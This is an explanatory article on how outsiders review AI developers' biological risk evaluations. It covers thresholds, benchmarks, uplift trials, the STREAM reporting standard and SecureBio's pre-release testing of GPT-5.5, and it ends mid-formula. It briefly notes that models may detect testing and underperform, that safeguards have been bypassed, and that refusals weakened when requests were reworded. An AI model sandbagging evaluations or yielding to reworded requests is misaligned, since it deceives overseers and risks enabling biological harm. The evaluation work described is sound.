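# External Review of AI Developers' Biological Risk Evaluations

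## What is a biological risk evaluation, and why should outsiders check it?

A biological risk evaluation is an AI developer's assessment of whether a model could materially help someone cause serious biological harm. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, use these evaluations to decide whether to release a model and how tightly to restrict it. External review is any check of that assessment by anyone outside the developer, such as government institutes, academics or specialist groups. Developers often work with SecureBio, a nonprofit that builds biology tests for AI systems, and with Red Queen Bio, as The Irish Times reported in *Artificial intelligence* in September 2026.

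Scientists do not yet agree on how large the danger is, according to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist quoted in the same report. In October 2026, Anthropic warned investors in a stock market filing that its most capable models had shown abilities that "could provide meaningful assistance to malicious actors" seeking such weapons, according to *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Both statements can be true, because a model may be able to help a weapon-maker even if very few people would try and fewer still would get everything else right.

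### From threat model to release decision

An evaluation starts with a threat model, which describes who might misuse the system, what they might do with it, and at which point the system would make the difference. The developer uses this to set a capability threshold in advance, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards such as trained refusals, content filters, monitoring and access controls. Because a company can't have someone build a weapon to measure this ability directly, it uses indirect tests. Staff then score the tests, interpret the results and advise the executives who decide on release.

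OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still called the foundation of its approach in May 2026, sets out these steps in order. Automated tests come first, most with an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI sets in advance to indicate that the model may have reached the dangerous level. Staff compile the results for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold, that it has not, or that the model needs further investigation, such as questioning by experts or a laboratory study. The group sends its recommendations to the company's leadership, who can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outsiders take part when OpenAI judges that a release warrants outside testing and that the testing is feasible.

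A mistake in the threat model affects every later step, because evaluators don't design tests for attackers they haven't considered. Some early studies measured whether chatbots helped people plan a biological attack. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) argued that "bioweapons planning" is an ambiguous and overly narrow measure. Someone with a competent plan is still far from having a weapon, and a pandemic could also begin with an accident. They proposed evaluating whether a model makes it substantially easier to do work that could cause large-scale outbreaks, whatever the user intends.

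People who start from a malicious user disagree about who that user is. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Georgetown University researcher Steph Batalis pointed out that people with the skill to carry out an attack don't necessarily want to; the United States alone trains nearly 10,000 biology and biomedical PhDs a year, and attacks remain very rare. That suggests focusing on motivated amateurs, who might get the missing skill from a model. But an evaluation built only around amateurs would not cover trained scientists, and in September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Most evaluations also concern laboratory work rather than other stages of an attack, and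 Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that the operational side is less well understood.

### Where the developers draw the line

OpenAI has two thresholds for biology and chemistry, High and Critical. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also defines two, labeled CB-1 and CB-2 in discussions of its model reports. A model report, also called a system card or model card, is a document that a developer publishes about a model's tests and safeguards.

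| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model makes possible | What the developer plans to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat, with meaningful help beyond the tools of 2021 | Put strong misuse safeguards in place before release, and strong security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody at all | An expert develops a highly dangerous new threat; or the model, connected to equipment, completes the whole production cycle of a regulated or new threat without human intervention | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
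| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining, and then deploying, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe | Maintain or improve its "ASL-3" protections |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team, with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Developing and deploying a new weapon on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists | Extend protections of at least that strength to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on early detection |

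OpenAI measures a novice's gain against the tools of 2021, and Anthropic measures a team's gain for CB-2 against a world with the best AI models of 2023. These fixed years matter because, if each new release were compared with last year's model, it could look like a small step while the total help available kept growing. The terms "meaningful" and "significantly" are weaker because they have no number attached, so the company that built the model also decides when it has met them.

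The company can also change the threshold. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to describe help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". In May 2026 the company changed it to require that a model substitute for world-leading expertise. Anthropic called this a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of company policies. A model could help such a team a good deal and still fall below the revised threshold because it could not replace a leading specialist.

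Older documents use the term ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3. In 2024, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* required that level of protection for any model that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The 2026 policy keeps ASL-3 as the name for a package of filters, access controls, adversarial testing and security measures. Anthropic now separates its own plans from a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

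OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) treated GPT-5.5 as High. *CB Threat Models*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's assessment, says that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model, has likely crossed CB-1. Newer systems have followed, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi's *AI #195* listed as recent releases in November 2026. A determination about an earlier model does not settle the level of a later one. But both companies have probably passed the lower threshold, so the harder judgement for each new flagship is whether it has reached the upper one.

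### What counts as evidence

Steph Guerra of RAND, a US think tank, told The Irish Times that "you can't test biology end to end", because that would mean somebody building a weapon. Developers therefore gather partial evidence.

The cheapest kind of evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. The test-taker reads a scenario and has to work out which factors matter, as SecureBio's Bryce Cai explained in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. Expert virologists, each tested only on questions within their own specialties, averaged about 22%. To test GPT-5.5, OpenAI used 350 SecureBio virology questions that it had kept out of training, and reported a median expert score of 22.1%.

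A human baseline that low is easy to misread, because a model that scored 40% would have beaten the typical specialist by a wide margin and still got most of the questions wrong. A high score also does not show that a beginner could use the answers. Each question is a single exchange, a limitation that Cai acknowledged, whereas someone in a laboratory has to notice that something has failed, describe it properly and act on the reply.

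Agentic tasks, in which the model uses software tools over several steps, come somewhat closer to real work. SecureBio has two sets of these tasks. ABC-Bench covers one-off biological jobs for which an agent writes scripts or protocols, and ABLE measures whether AI models make specialised biology software easier to use. SecureBio has checked some of the resulting protocols in a laboratory. Developers also ask experts to probe a model in long conversations for rare knowledge that a fixed question set would miss.

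An uplift trial measures how much a model improves people's performance on a task. One group attempts the task with the model and another with ordinary resources such as the internet, and the difference between their results is the uplift. A benchmark cannot measure this difference. In February 2026, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues wrote that although models score increasingly well on benchmarks, "it remains unclear whether they uplift novice users" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*).

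SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks biorisk evidence in four tiers. The lowest is theoretical argument. The second is "evals", a broad tier that includes benchmarks, agentic tasks and expert probing, though a realistic agentic task is more persuasive than a multiple-choice exam. The third is uplift studies in real laboratories, and the highest is AI-enabled incidents and near-misses. Demonstrations, such as a single alarming transcript, do not have their own tier because SecureBio regards them as a way to communicate stronger evidence.

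SecureBio builds evaluations and so has an interest in defending them, but its argument about cost is hard to dismiss. By its estimate, a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to rerun, while an uplift study large enough to be informative costs millions and might happen once a year, by which time the models have changed. SecureBio proposes using the occasional uplift study to find out which benchmark results track real success. As a first step, researchers at SecureBio and RAND analysed transcripts from a 2025 laboratory trial and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. A benchmark could then test whether newer models still make those errors.

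### How a score becomes a judgement

A score can be too high or too low for reasons unrelated to biology. If test answers leak into the training data, the model may reproduce them from memory, so test-makers keep some items private in a holdout set. Scores that are too low are more dangerous. A model may refuse to answer, so developers often test a helpful-only model, a version without trained refusals. The model may also lack the tools or prompting that a determined user would supply, or it may detect that it is being tested and underperform. For these reasons, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

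Someone then has to choose what to compare the scores with. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used the median expert on a virology test, the 80th percentile of 12 PhD scientists (36.4%) on another troubleshooting test, and a consensus expert baseline of 54% on a test about published protocols. GPT-5.5 passed the virology baseline but missed the protocol one. It also fell short of the 80% consensus expert baseline on a private test of hands-on know-how, while GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with more computation when answering, reached 81.67%.

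OpenAI also decided in advance that it would investigate further if a model's score in general biochemistry rose 30% over the previous model's. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.26%, up from its predecessor's 30.97%. OpenAI measured the increase in percentage points, and about 8 points is far below the threshold. As a relative increase, it is 27%, just under the threshold. Because each model is compared only with the one before it, a series of moderate gains might never reach 30%. None of these results automatically determined the model's classification, and OpenAI continued to treat it as High, as it had GPT-5.4.

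### Showing danger and ruling it out

A tester can show that a model is dangerous with one convincing success, but ruling danger out means believing that nobody with better tools, more patience or a cleverer approach would succeed where the testers failed. SecureBio accepts that a model's poor performance can count as evidence of safety, provided the testers made a serious effort to draw out its abilities. Even a laboratory trial can mislead. If it has too few participants or a poorly chosen task, it may find "no effect" only because it could not detect one.

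Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed its weapons threshold, though it had ruled this out for every earlier model. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but released it under ASL-3 protections as a precaution. OpenAI applied the same reasoning to cyber capabilities in August 2026, when it announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities in a forthcoming model.

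The reasoning holds up because missing a real danger would do far more harm than adding unnecessary safeguards. Suppose the first error would cause a loss of *L* and the second a loss of *c*, and that the safeguards would prevent the harm. They are then worth having whenever the probability of danger exceeds *c/L*. If *L* is a thousand times *c*, any probability above one in a thousand is enough. The weak point is the assumption that the safeguards work. According to Sputnik, Anthropic's filing cited cases in which people had bypassed them.

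OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections. It must say so publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and not meaningfully raise the overall risk. OpenAI itself judges whether it meets each of these conditions.

### The case for an outside check, and against it

The inequality above also explains much of the case for outside review. Safeguards hurt the developer by delaying launches and leaving some customers' legitimate questions unanswered. But if a model were wrongly judged safe, most of the harm would fall on people who never bought it and had no say in its release. A company that counted only its own losses would set *L* far too low, even if everyone acted in good faith. SecureBio also raises the possibility of bad faith, in which a firm suppresses a model's performance on a dangerous-capability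 test while the underlying ability continues to grow.

Outside review matters most where an evaluation involves judgement. The people who write a threat model tend to choose tests that fit it and then interpret the results using its assumptions. Outsiders can ask why the evaluation left out a kind of attacker, or why the threshold was the median expert in one test and the 80th percentile in another. Readers of a public report can ask some of these questions, but much of the evidence is private, often for good reason, since publishing a realistic test of dangerous ability may itself be hazardous. Someone outside the company then has to see that evidence on the public's behalf.

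Developers have good reasons to do the testing themselves. They know the system best, including how it was trained and which settings bring out its full ability. They can test throughout training, when there is still time to act on a warning, whereas an outsider who arrives shortly before launch sees a nearly finished product. They also see how customers use the model after launch, which allowed Anthropic to detect the scientists it blocked. Finally, each additional person who handles sensitive test material increases the risk that it leaks.

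These are good reasons to keep internal testing, but they do not answer the objection that the developer is assessing its own model. Outside reviewers, however, depend on the access the company grants and may share its assumptions. OpenAI, for example, used SecureBio's virology questions in its own testing of GPT-5.5 and also had SecureBio evaluate the model externally, so an error in SecureBio's view of what matters could affect both evaluations. Reviewers therefore contribute more by challenging the threat model and the interpretation of the scores than by rerunning the developer's tests. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which safety arguments were adequate. It added that no well-established organisations or procedures yet existed for the comprehensive public review it wanted of its own risk reports.

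## What can readers learn from a developer's published report?

Anyone can review a developer's biological risk evaluation by reading the model report, without the company's permission. This is the weakest form of external review because readers see only what the company chose to publish. They can't rerun a private test or question the staff who interpreted the scores, as reviewers with access to unpublished material sometimes can. But they can check whether the published results support the report's conclusion and notice when a fact they need is missing.

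*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist that readers can use to judge a developer's report. The "Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports" has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. The three lead authors each drafted a version, building on an earlier checklist by one of the co-authors, and merged the drafts. They then consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Five people graded two model reports using a late draft, to test whether different readers would reach the same grades. The consultation made the standard easier to follow, but it also gave companies some influence over the criteria readers would use to judge their reports.

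A developer earns half a point on a criterion for reporting the minimum information, and a full point for also reporting all or most of the rest. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion.

### From a one-line claim to a full one

Suppose a fictional company, Larkfield, publishes this sentence about its new model: "Heron 2 scored 61% on our virology troubleshooting test, below expert level."

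A reader can't tell what danger Larkfield wanted the test to detect. Under STREAM, Larkfield would have to name the kind of attacker it has in mind and explain why the test suits that threat. It would also state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" the dangerous ability, and whether it chose those scores before testing. It would include a sample question and answer, with sensitive parts removed, and say whether the sample is typical.

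Nine more criteria cover how the test works, including the number of questions, the answer format, who wrote the answer key and who checked it. If people or software grade open-ended answers, the developer describes the graders, their instructions and how often they agreed. These details can change what a score means. Picking one correct option from a list is usually easier than picking all the correct ones, and automated graders have been known to favour models from their own family.

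Larkfield would also have to specify which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were on, and how hard it tried to draw out the model's ability with prompts, tools and computing time. The way it counted refusals could be enough to reverse its conclusion. Suppose the test had 200 questions, of which Heron 2 answered 122 correctly, got 54 wrong and refused 24. Counting refusals as failures gives 122/200, or 61%. Excluding them gives 122/176, or 69%, which is its refusal-corrected score. If the experts averaged 66%, Heron 2 would beat them only if Larkfield excluded refusals.

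STREAM requires developers to report suitable summary statistics (usually the average and the best score), the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, and any results under different test conditions. If a model answers *n* independent questions with accuracy *p*, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 61% on 200 questions, this is about 3.4 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 54% to 68%. The experts' 66% lies inside that range, so "below expert level" would be weakly supported even if the model had refused no questions.

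Larkfield would also have to report how many experts took part in its human baseline, their qualifications, how it recruited them, what they scored, and what time, tools and incentives they had. Careless testing of humans produces a low baseline, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is. A baseline from a few exceptional specialists makes the model look less dangerous than it is. A developer with no human baseline must explain why and offer another comparison. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing a model only with other models can hide a dangerous level of ability, since the models used for comparison keep improving too.

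The remaining criteria concern the judgement. Larkfield would explain how much each test counted, what evidence would have changed its conclusion, how long staff had to consider the results before release, whether they disagreed, and what it expects over the next few months. A version that met the standard might read like this:

> This test bears on our novice threat model, in which a person with an undergraduate science degree needs help when laboratory work fails. It measures advice on troubleshooting, which our consultants consider a major obstacle for novices, but not hands-on skill. We used all 200 questions. Each had several correct options, and the model had to choose all of them and no others. Two outside virologists wrote the answer key and two more checked it. A redacted sample question of average difficulty appears below with its answer. We tested the released version of Heron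 2, which has refusal training and content filters, and a helpful-only version, which has neither. Both could search the web, and the annex gives our prompts, settings and computing limits. We did not try to get past the released version's refusals, because the helpful-only version covers that case. Over ten runs, the helpful-only version averaged 69% (95% confidence interval 63–75%), with a best run of 72%. Without web search it averaged 64%. The released version averaged 61% (54–68%) over ten runs and refused 12% of questions. For comparison, 30 virologists with PhDs, recruited through professional societies, averaged 66% (60–72%). Each answered 20 questions in their own specialty, with web search but no AI, up to 30 minutes per question and a bonus for high scores. Most took about 12 minutes per question. Before testing, we told a government institute that a score below 40%, the average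 for science undergraduates, would rule out expert-level troubleshooting. We cannot rule it out, and this test was our main reason for applying our strongest safeguards. Nine staff had 12 days to consider the results before release. Two wanted a longer delay, and the chief executive read their objections before approving the launch. Based on past models, we expect better prompting to add a few points within six months, and our next model to exceed the expert average.

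The reassuring claim has disappeared from the longer version, because Larkfield's own figures don't support it.

Some of these details could help an attacker or reveal commercial secrets. A developer may leave them out without losing marks if it shares them with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that party's statement about them. Readers still can't check the details themselves, but they can read a statement from someone who has seen them.

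STREAM grades how well a developer reports an evaluation, so a candid account of a bad evaluation could earn full marks. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using it to decide whether a model is safe. STREAM covers only benchmarks, leaving uplift trials and expert probing for later versions. Information counts only if it appears in the model report, so a company that uses a published benchmark has to include the human scores there to get credit for them.

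### Three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the standard. For most benchmarks, two of the researchers graded separately and wrote down their reasons, then all three met to settle disagreements, occasionally by majority vote. For Gemini, only one researcher did the initial grading. They sent the draft grades to the companies and considered any objections before finalising the grades.

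Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, which leaves 23 to satisfy. Across all their benchmarks, the companies together met 16 of the 23 at least partly, including eight fully. No company came close to that total on a single test. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23 applicable criteria met at least partly, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. OpenAI met 11 of 20 on a test about laboratory protocols but only 8 of 22 on its long-form biology questions. Companies could therefore improve a good deal by copying one another. For example, Google DeepMind reported confidence intervals for its virology scores but no human baseline, while the other two reported a human baseline but no confidence intervals.

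Seven criteria went unmet in all three reports. None of the companies printed a sample question, fully described how it had drawn out the model's ability, or specified what evidence would have led it to a different conclusion. Secrecy explains some of this, but Reed and colleagues point out that a company can redact a sample question, and that publishing one question is far less likely to contaminate training data than publishing the whole test. They are more sympathetic about the last omission, because companies that weigh all their evidence together may find it hard to specify in advance which combination of results would change their conclusion. They suggest that companies instead publish an indicative set of such results, which need not be binding.

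One of their case studies shows how much a missing explanation can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its earlier model o1 both scored 59% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, using a format in which the model picks a single correct answer. A reader of the report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology troubleshooting. In the harder format that SecureBio recommends, where the model must pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI was not concealing the improvement, since it had disclosed its format and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out.

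The researchers also added human scores from other publications to Google DeepMind's results. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. This comparison also has a flaw, because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test.

The study covers one season and three companies, which the researchers picked partly because their reports were among the most detailed available. It therefore reveals little about companies that publish less. The companies had written their reports before STREAM existed, so they could not have been trying to follow it. All three researchers had helped write the standard they were applying, and they acknowledged that reasonable readers might grade some items differently. Overall, they had the impression that reports had become more detailed over time.

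### A report from 2026

Readers can use OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, published in April 2026, to spot-check whether reporting has improved. The table compares the card's biology section with a few of the criteria to show how a reader can use the standard. It is not a full grading, and newer models have since appeared.

| Criterion | What OpenAI printed | What a reader still lacks |
|---|---|---|
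| Number of questions | 350 on virology; 108 on published protocols; three on each of 52 unpublished protocols | A count for the multiple-choice test of hands-on know-how |
| Human baseline | 19 PhD scientists for the published protocols; 12 PhD experts for the unpublished ones | The time, resources and incentives they had |
| Scores that would cause concern | 50% on a protein-binding test; an 80% win rate against a free DNA design tool | A stated score that would rule danger out on the virology test |
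| Elicitation | A general statement that it used prompting and tools "where relevant", with more detail for some tests | The prompts, and the computing limits for most tests |
| Sample question | Descriptions of the kinds of question | A question with its answer |

The stated thresholds are useful because readers can compare them with the results. In the protein-binding test, the model sees five similar candidates and must identify which bind to a target. OpenAI set the level of concern at 50% because errors add up over a long project, so one step with a low success rate can hold back the rest. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, down from its predecessor's 3.46%, and OpenAI concluded that the model had minimal ability.

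That low score may partly reflect how the model answered. Only one of the five candidates in each set binds, so someone who picked one at random would be right a fifth of the time. But OpenAI did not tell the model how many to choose, and a model that kept naming several might fail even when the right one was among them. A sample question and response would probably show whether this happened.

OpenAI's treatment of refusals raises a similar problem. For the test of hands-on know-how, OpenAI reported both the original scores and the scores if every refusal counted as a success, which gives an upper bound. (For Larkfield's model, this would be 146/200, or 73%.) But it also wrote that GPT-5.5 fell short of the expert baseline "when we exclude refusals", and it is unclear which calculation this means.

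OpenAI also doesn't explain in the biology section what would have changed its conclusion. In the cybersecurity section, it explains which extra tests it used to rule out its Critical level, but it doesn't do the same for biology.

Readers can sometimes check a company's summary of outside testing against the tester's own account. SecureBio published its findings on GPT-5.5 separately, and its dates and main results match those in the system card. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions, which OpenAI disclosed were slightly different from the model it released. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of eight developers, records that Anthropic ran its final tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the released version, so readers don't have to guess how much a difference between versions matters.

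### Whether the tests measure the danger

Even a complete report is of little use if the test has little to do with real attacks. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, June 2025) examined what eight developers had published. The article, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found no information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run any biological evaluations. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

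Most of the public benchmarks were nearly saturated, meaning that models scored close to the maximum and the tests could no longer distinguish strong models from stronger ones. SecureBio's virology test was an exception. Anthropic had called it saturated because Claude Opus 4 beat the expert baseline, but the best score by any model was then 43.8%, and Ho and Berg thought the description was probably a mistake. They also argued that a low benchmark score is easier to interpret than a high one, because a high score leaves open whether the model could help with messier real work. In one common test, models look for errors planted in published protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct version.

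For many of the other evaluations, Ho and Berg could not work out what the results meant. Anthropic had run a trial in which people tried to plan the acquisition of a biological weapon, and it set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold would be 125%. If scores stop at 100%, the largest possible improvement is fourfold and no model could reach the threshold. If scores can go higher, the threshold may be sensible, but Anthropic had not published the range, though doing so would hardly have helped an attacker. Anthropic had still published more about its evaluations than the other companies, and nobody could have spotted the problem without that detail.

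The third complaint was that the evaluations barely addressed the physical obstacles to building a weapon, such as manual laboratory skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg did not find this decisive because, in their reading, virologists do not rank manual skill far above the other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories. They concluded that the evaluations gave no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that nobody could rule it out. They therefore thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4.

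Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, had been more sceptical. Their author list includes academics and civil society researchers, along with staff of Cohere and Mistral AI, two companies that build language models and so have an interest in the answer. They reviewed four early studies of whether language models helped people plan an attack:

- In a 2023 study, three groups of three or four students used chatbots, and its authors concluded that such models would make pandemic agents widely accessible. They had no comparison group using only the internet.
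- RAND added that comparison in a study with 45 participants. The plans of people with a model were not significantly better.
- OpenAI tested 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates and also found no statistically significant difference.
- Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3 but did not give the number of participants or their expertise.

One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in all but the first of these. Peppin and colleagues also objected that the studies covered only information and planning, an early stage of an attack. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, make the agent and release it, and no one had shown how better information changed the odds of completing those steps. They argued that researchers should analyse every stage of an attack and pay more attention to specialised biology models.

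Their point about the whole chain is stronger than their reading of the trials. They criticised the studies for small samples, yet concluded from the lack of significant differences that current models did not meaningfully raise the risk. Small studies can fail to find a significant difference even when a real one exists. They acknowledged that the finding applied to the models of the time and that dismissing future risk would be irresponsible.

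The two critiques describe much the same gaps in the evidence and differ mainly over who has to prove what. Peppin and colleagues wanted strong evidence of danger before policymakers acted on it, while Ho and Berg thought the failure to rule out danger was enough to justify safeguards. If missing a real danger would do far more harm than taking an unnecessary precaution, Ho and Berg have the better argument about safeguards, though that doesn't show the danger is real.

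Later work has answered some of these objections. Researchers have run uplift studies with novices on newer models, and *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026), a science blog post, lists two from that year, including one on computer-based tasks. OpenAI has added a test built from unpublished protocols, which a model can't have memorised. *2025 in Review*, by Mueller and Donoughe (2026) at SecureBio, describes a shift from testing whether a model knows biology to testing whether it expands harmful capabilities. STREAM addresses the complaint about undisclosed details, but only where developers follow it. The GPT-5.5 system card still has several of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found in the spring 2025 reports.

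The objection about the whole chain remains largely unanswered, because a set of questions can't measure whether someone could obtain materials or a laboratory. STREAM also doesn't cover how well a company's safeguards work. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge this. Once a developer accepts that its model may be dangerous, the case for releasing it rests mainly on those safeguards, but readers have no checklist like STREAM for assessing them.

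## What does an outside evaluator do before a model is released?

A developer can let outside evaluators test a model before release, so that they can ask it new questions instead of reading about its answers. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, lists three purposes for this work: confirming the developer's results, testing the model by a different method, and supplying expertise the developer lacks.

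To confirm a result, an evaluator can rerun the developer's test with the same prompts and scoring rules. Evaluators usually choose results that are surprising or close to a threshold. A rerun can expose a programming mistake, a biased scoring rule, or a score that changes when someone slightly rewords the prompt. But it may require nearly the same version of the model and complete documentation, which are often hard to get. An evaluator can also review a test's design without running it, for example by asking whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. A design review won't catch mistakes in how staff run the test.

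Evaluators who use a different method choose their own tests or try to get past the safeguards as an attacker would. A conclusion that two teams reach in different ways is less likely to rest on one team's mistake. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the quality of these methods varies and that few people combine skill in testing AI with deep knowledge of a field such as biology. It also allows a company's own staff to do some of this work if they are sufficiently independent of the internal testing team, which may be useful but isn't external review.

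Outsiders who supply expertise typically help the developer design its own tests. Their help can make an evaluation much better without providing any check on it, so a list of outside partners in a model report doesn't show how much outside scrutiny took place. The Forum's members are the companies under review, and its report describes what they do or have considered, not what anyone should require of them.

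SecureBio supplies questions for OpenAI's own testing and also assesses the company's models with tests that SecureBio selects. Its report on GPT-5.5 describes one of these assessments in detail.

### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5

SecureBio had access to two checkpoints, or saved versions of the unfinished model, for about a week in April 2026. OpenAI had switched off the content filters outside the model that block hazardous queries. The refusals OpenAI had trained into the model itself remained, and they caused most of the later difficulties.

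SecureBio began with four knowledge benchmarks. It ran each at least ten times on the later checkpoint, with the model set to reason at length before answering.

| Test | What it covers | Score | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (full set, including images) | Troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses | 52.0% | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs | 56.2% | None |
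| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work on pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse | 64.7% | 0.1% |
| World-Class Bio | Rare knowledge that only a handful of specialists have | 53.2% | 4.9% |

The virology score, 52.0%, was the highest SecureBio had recorded. It isn't comparable with the scores SecureBio reports for a text-only version of the test, which leaves out the questions with images. The checkpoint outscored every human expert on all four tests, except one person who had answered only two World-Class Bio questions. Many of the experts had answered only part of a test, so some individual scores are based on few questions.

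SecureBio reports a margin of 0.3 percentage points for the virology score, which appears to measure how much the score varied when the model took the same test repeatedly. That margin is useful for comparing two models on this test. It is too narrow for a claim about virology troubleshooting in general, because a different set of 322 questions might have been easier or harder. That uncertainty is about 2.8 points, calculated with the standard-error formula used for Larkfield's test.

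SecureBio says the other three tests are not public. It also keeps a holdout set for its evaluations and regularly compares models' scores on that set with their scores on the remaining questions, since a large gap could mean that some of the remaining questions have leaked.

SecureBio then ran two sets of agentic tasks. In ABC-Bench, the model has to design DNA fragments, work on a problem involving the screening that DNA synthesis companies use to catch dangerous orders, and write code for a laboratory robot. The checkpoint matched or beat GPT-5.4 on all three tasks and outperformed the median human expert, but it set no records. It reasoned well about biology but sometimes made simple errors, such as indenting its code wrongly, so poor tool use may have lowered its scores. ABLE has nine tasks that follow a protein design project from planning to choosing the best candidates. The model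 showed a strong grasp of the biology and the software, but it refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little from the remaining attempts.

Finally, three biologists with PhDs and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours questioning the two checkpoints. They assessed how readily the model answered high-risk questions and how much "dual-use" knowledge it had, meaning knowledge with both legitimate and harmful applications. The model usually discussed concepts but left out practical detail. SecureBio thought this would probably limit how much it could help a novice, but that an experienced scientist might still benefit from advice about which direction to take or how to use design software. Refusals sometimes weakened when the biologists reworded a request.

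The conversations produced evidence that a fixed set of questions could not have produced. Given a research aim and a set of samples, the later checkpoint proposed experiments that largely matched a real but unpublished study, so it is unlikely to have copied the plan. It also misread a published paper and repeated the false conclusion under further questioning until the expert pointed out the mistake. Two of the three biologists struggled to establish how much the model knew about their own specialties in virology, the subjects they were best placed to judge, because it kept refusing to answer.

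SecureBio also tried to measure refusals directly with BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts that experts sorted into those a model should refuse and those it should answer. The GPT-5.5 checkpoint answered harmless prompts about as readily as GPT-5.4 and refused fewer harmful ones. But GPT-5.4 was tested with its content filters on, while OpenAI had switched off the filters for the GPT-5.5 checkpoint, so SecureBio drew no clear conclusion about how well GPT-5.5 would refuse harmful prompts after release.

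SecureBio judged overall that GPT-5.5's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". It was not saying that the model had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. SecureBio had not systematically tried to break the safeguards and said it did not know whether they would hold against a highly motivated user.

### Why refusals make scores hard to read

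Suppose a model gets 100 questions, refuses 35, and answers 42 of the other 65 correctly. If the evaluator counts refusals as failures, the model scores 42%. If the evaluator leaves refusals out, the refusal-corrected score is 42/65, or about 65%.

Neither figure settles the model's ability, because nobody knows how it would have done on the 35 questions it refused. If it refused a fraction *r* of the questions, got a fraction *a* of the others right, and would have got a fraction *q* of the refused ones right, its score without refusals would be:

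(1 − *r*)*a* + *rq*

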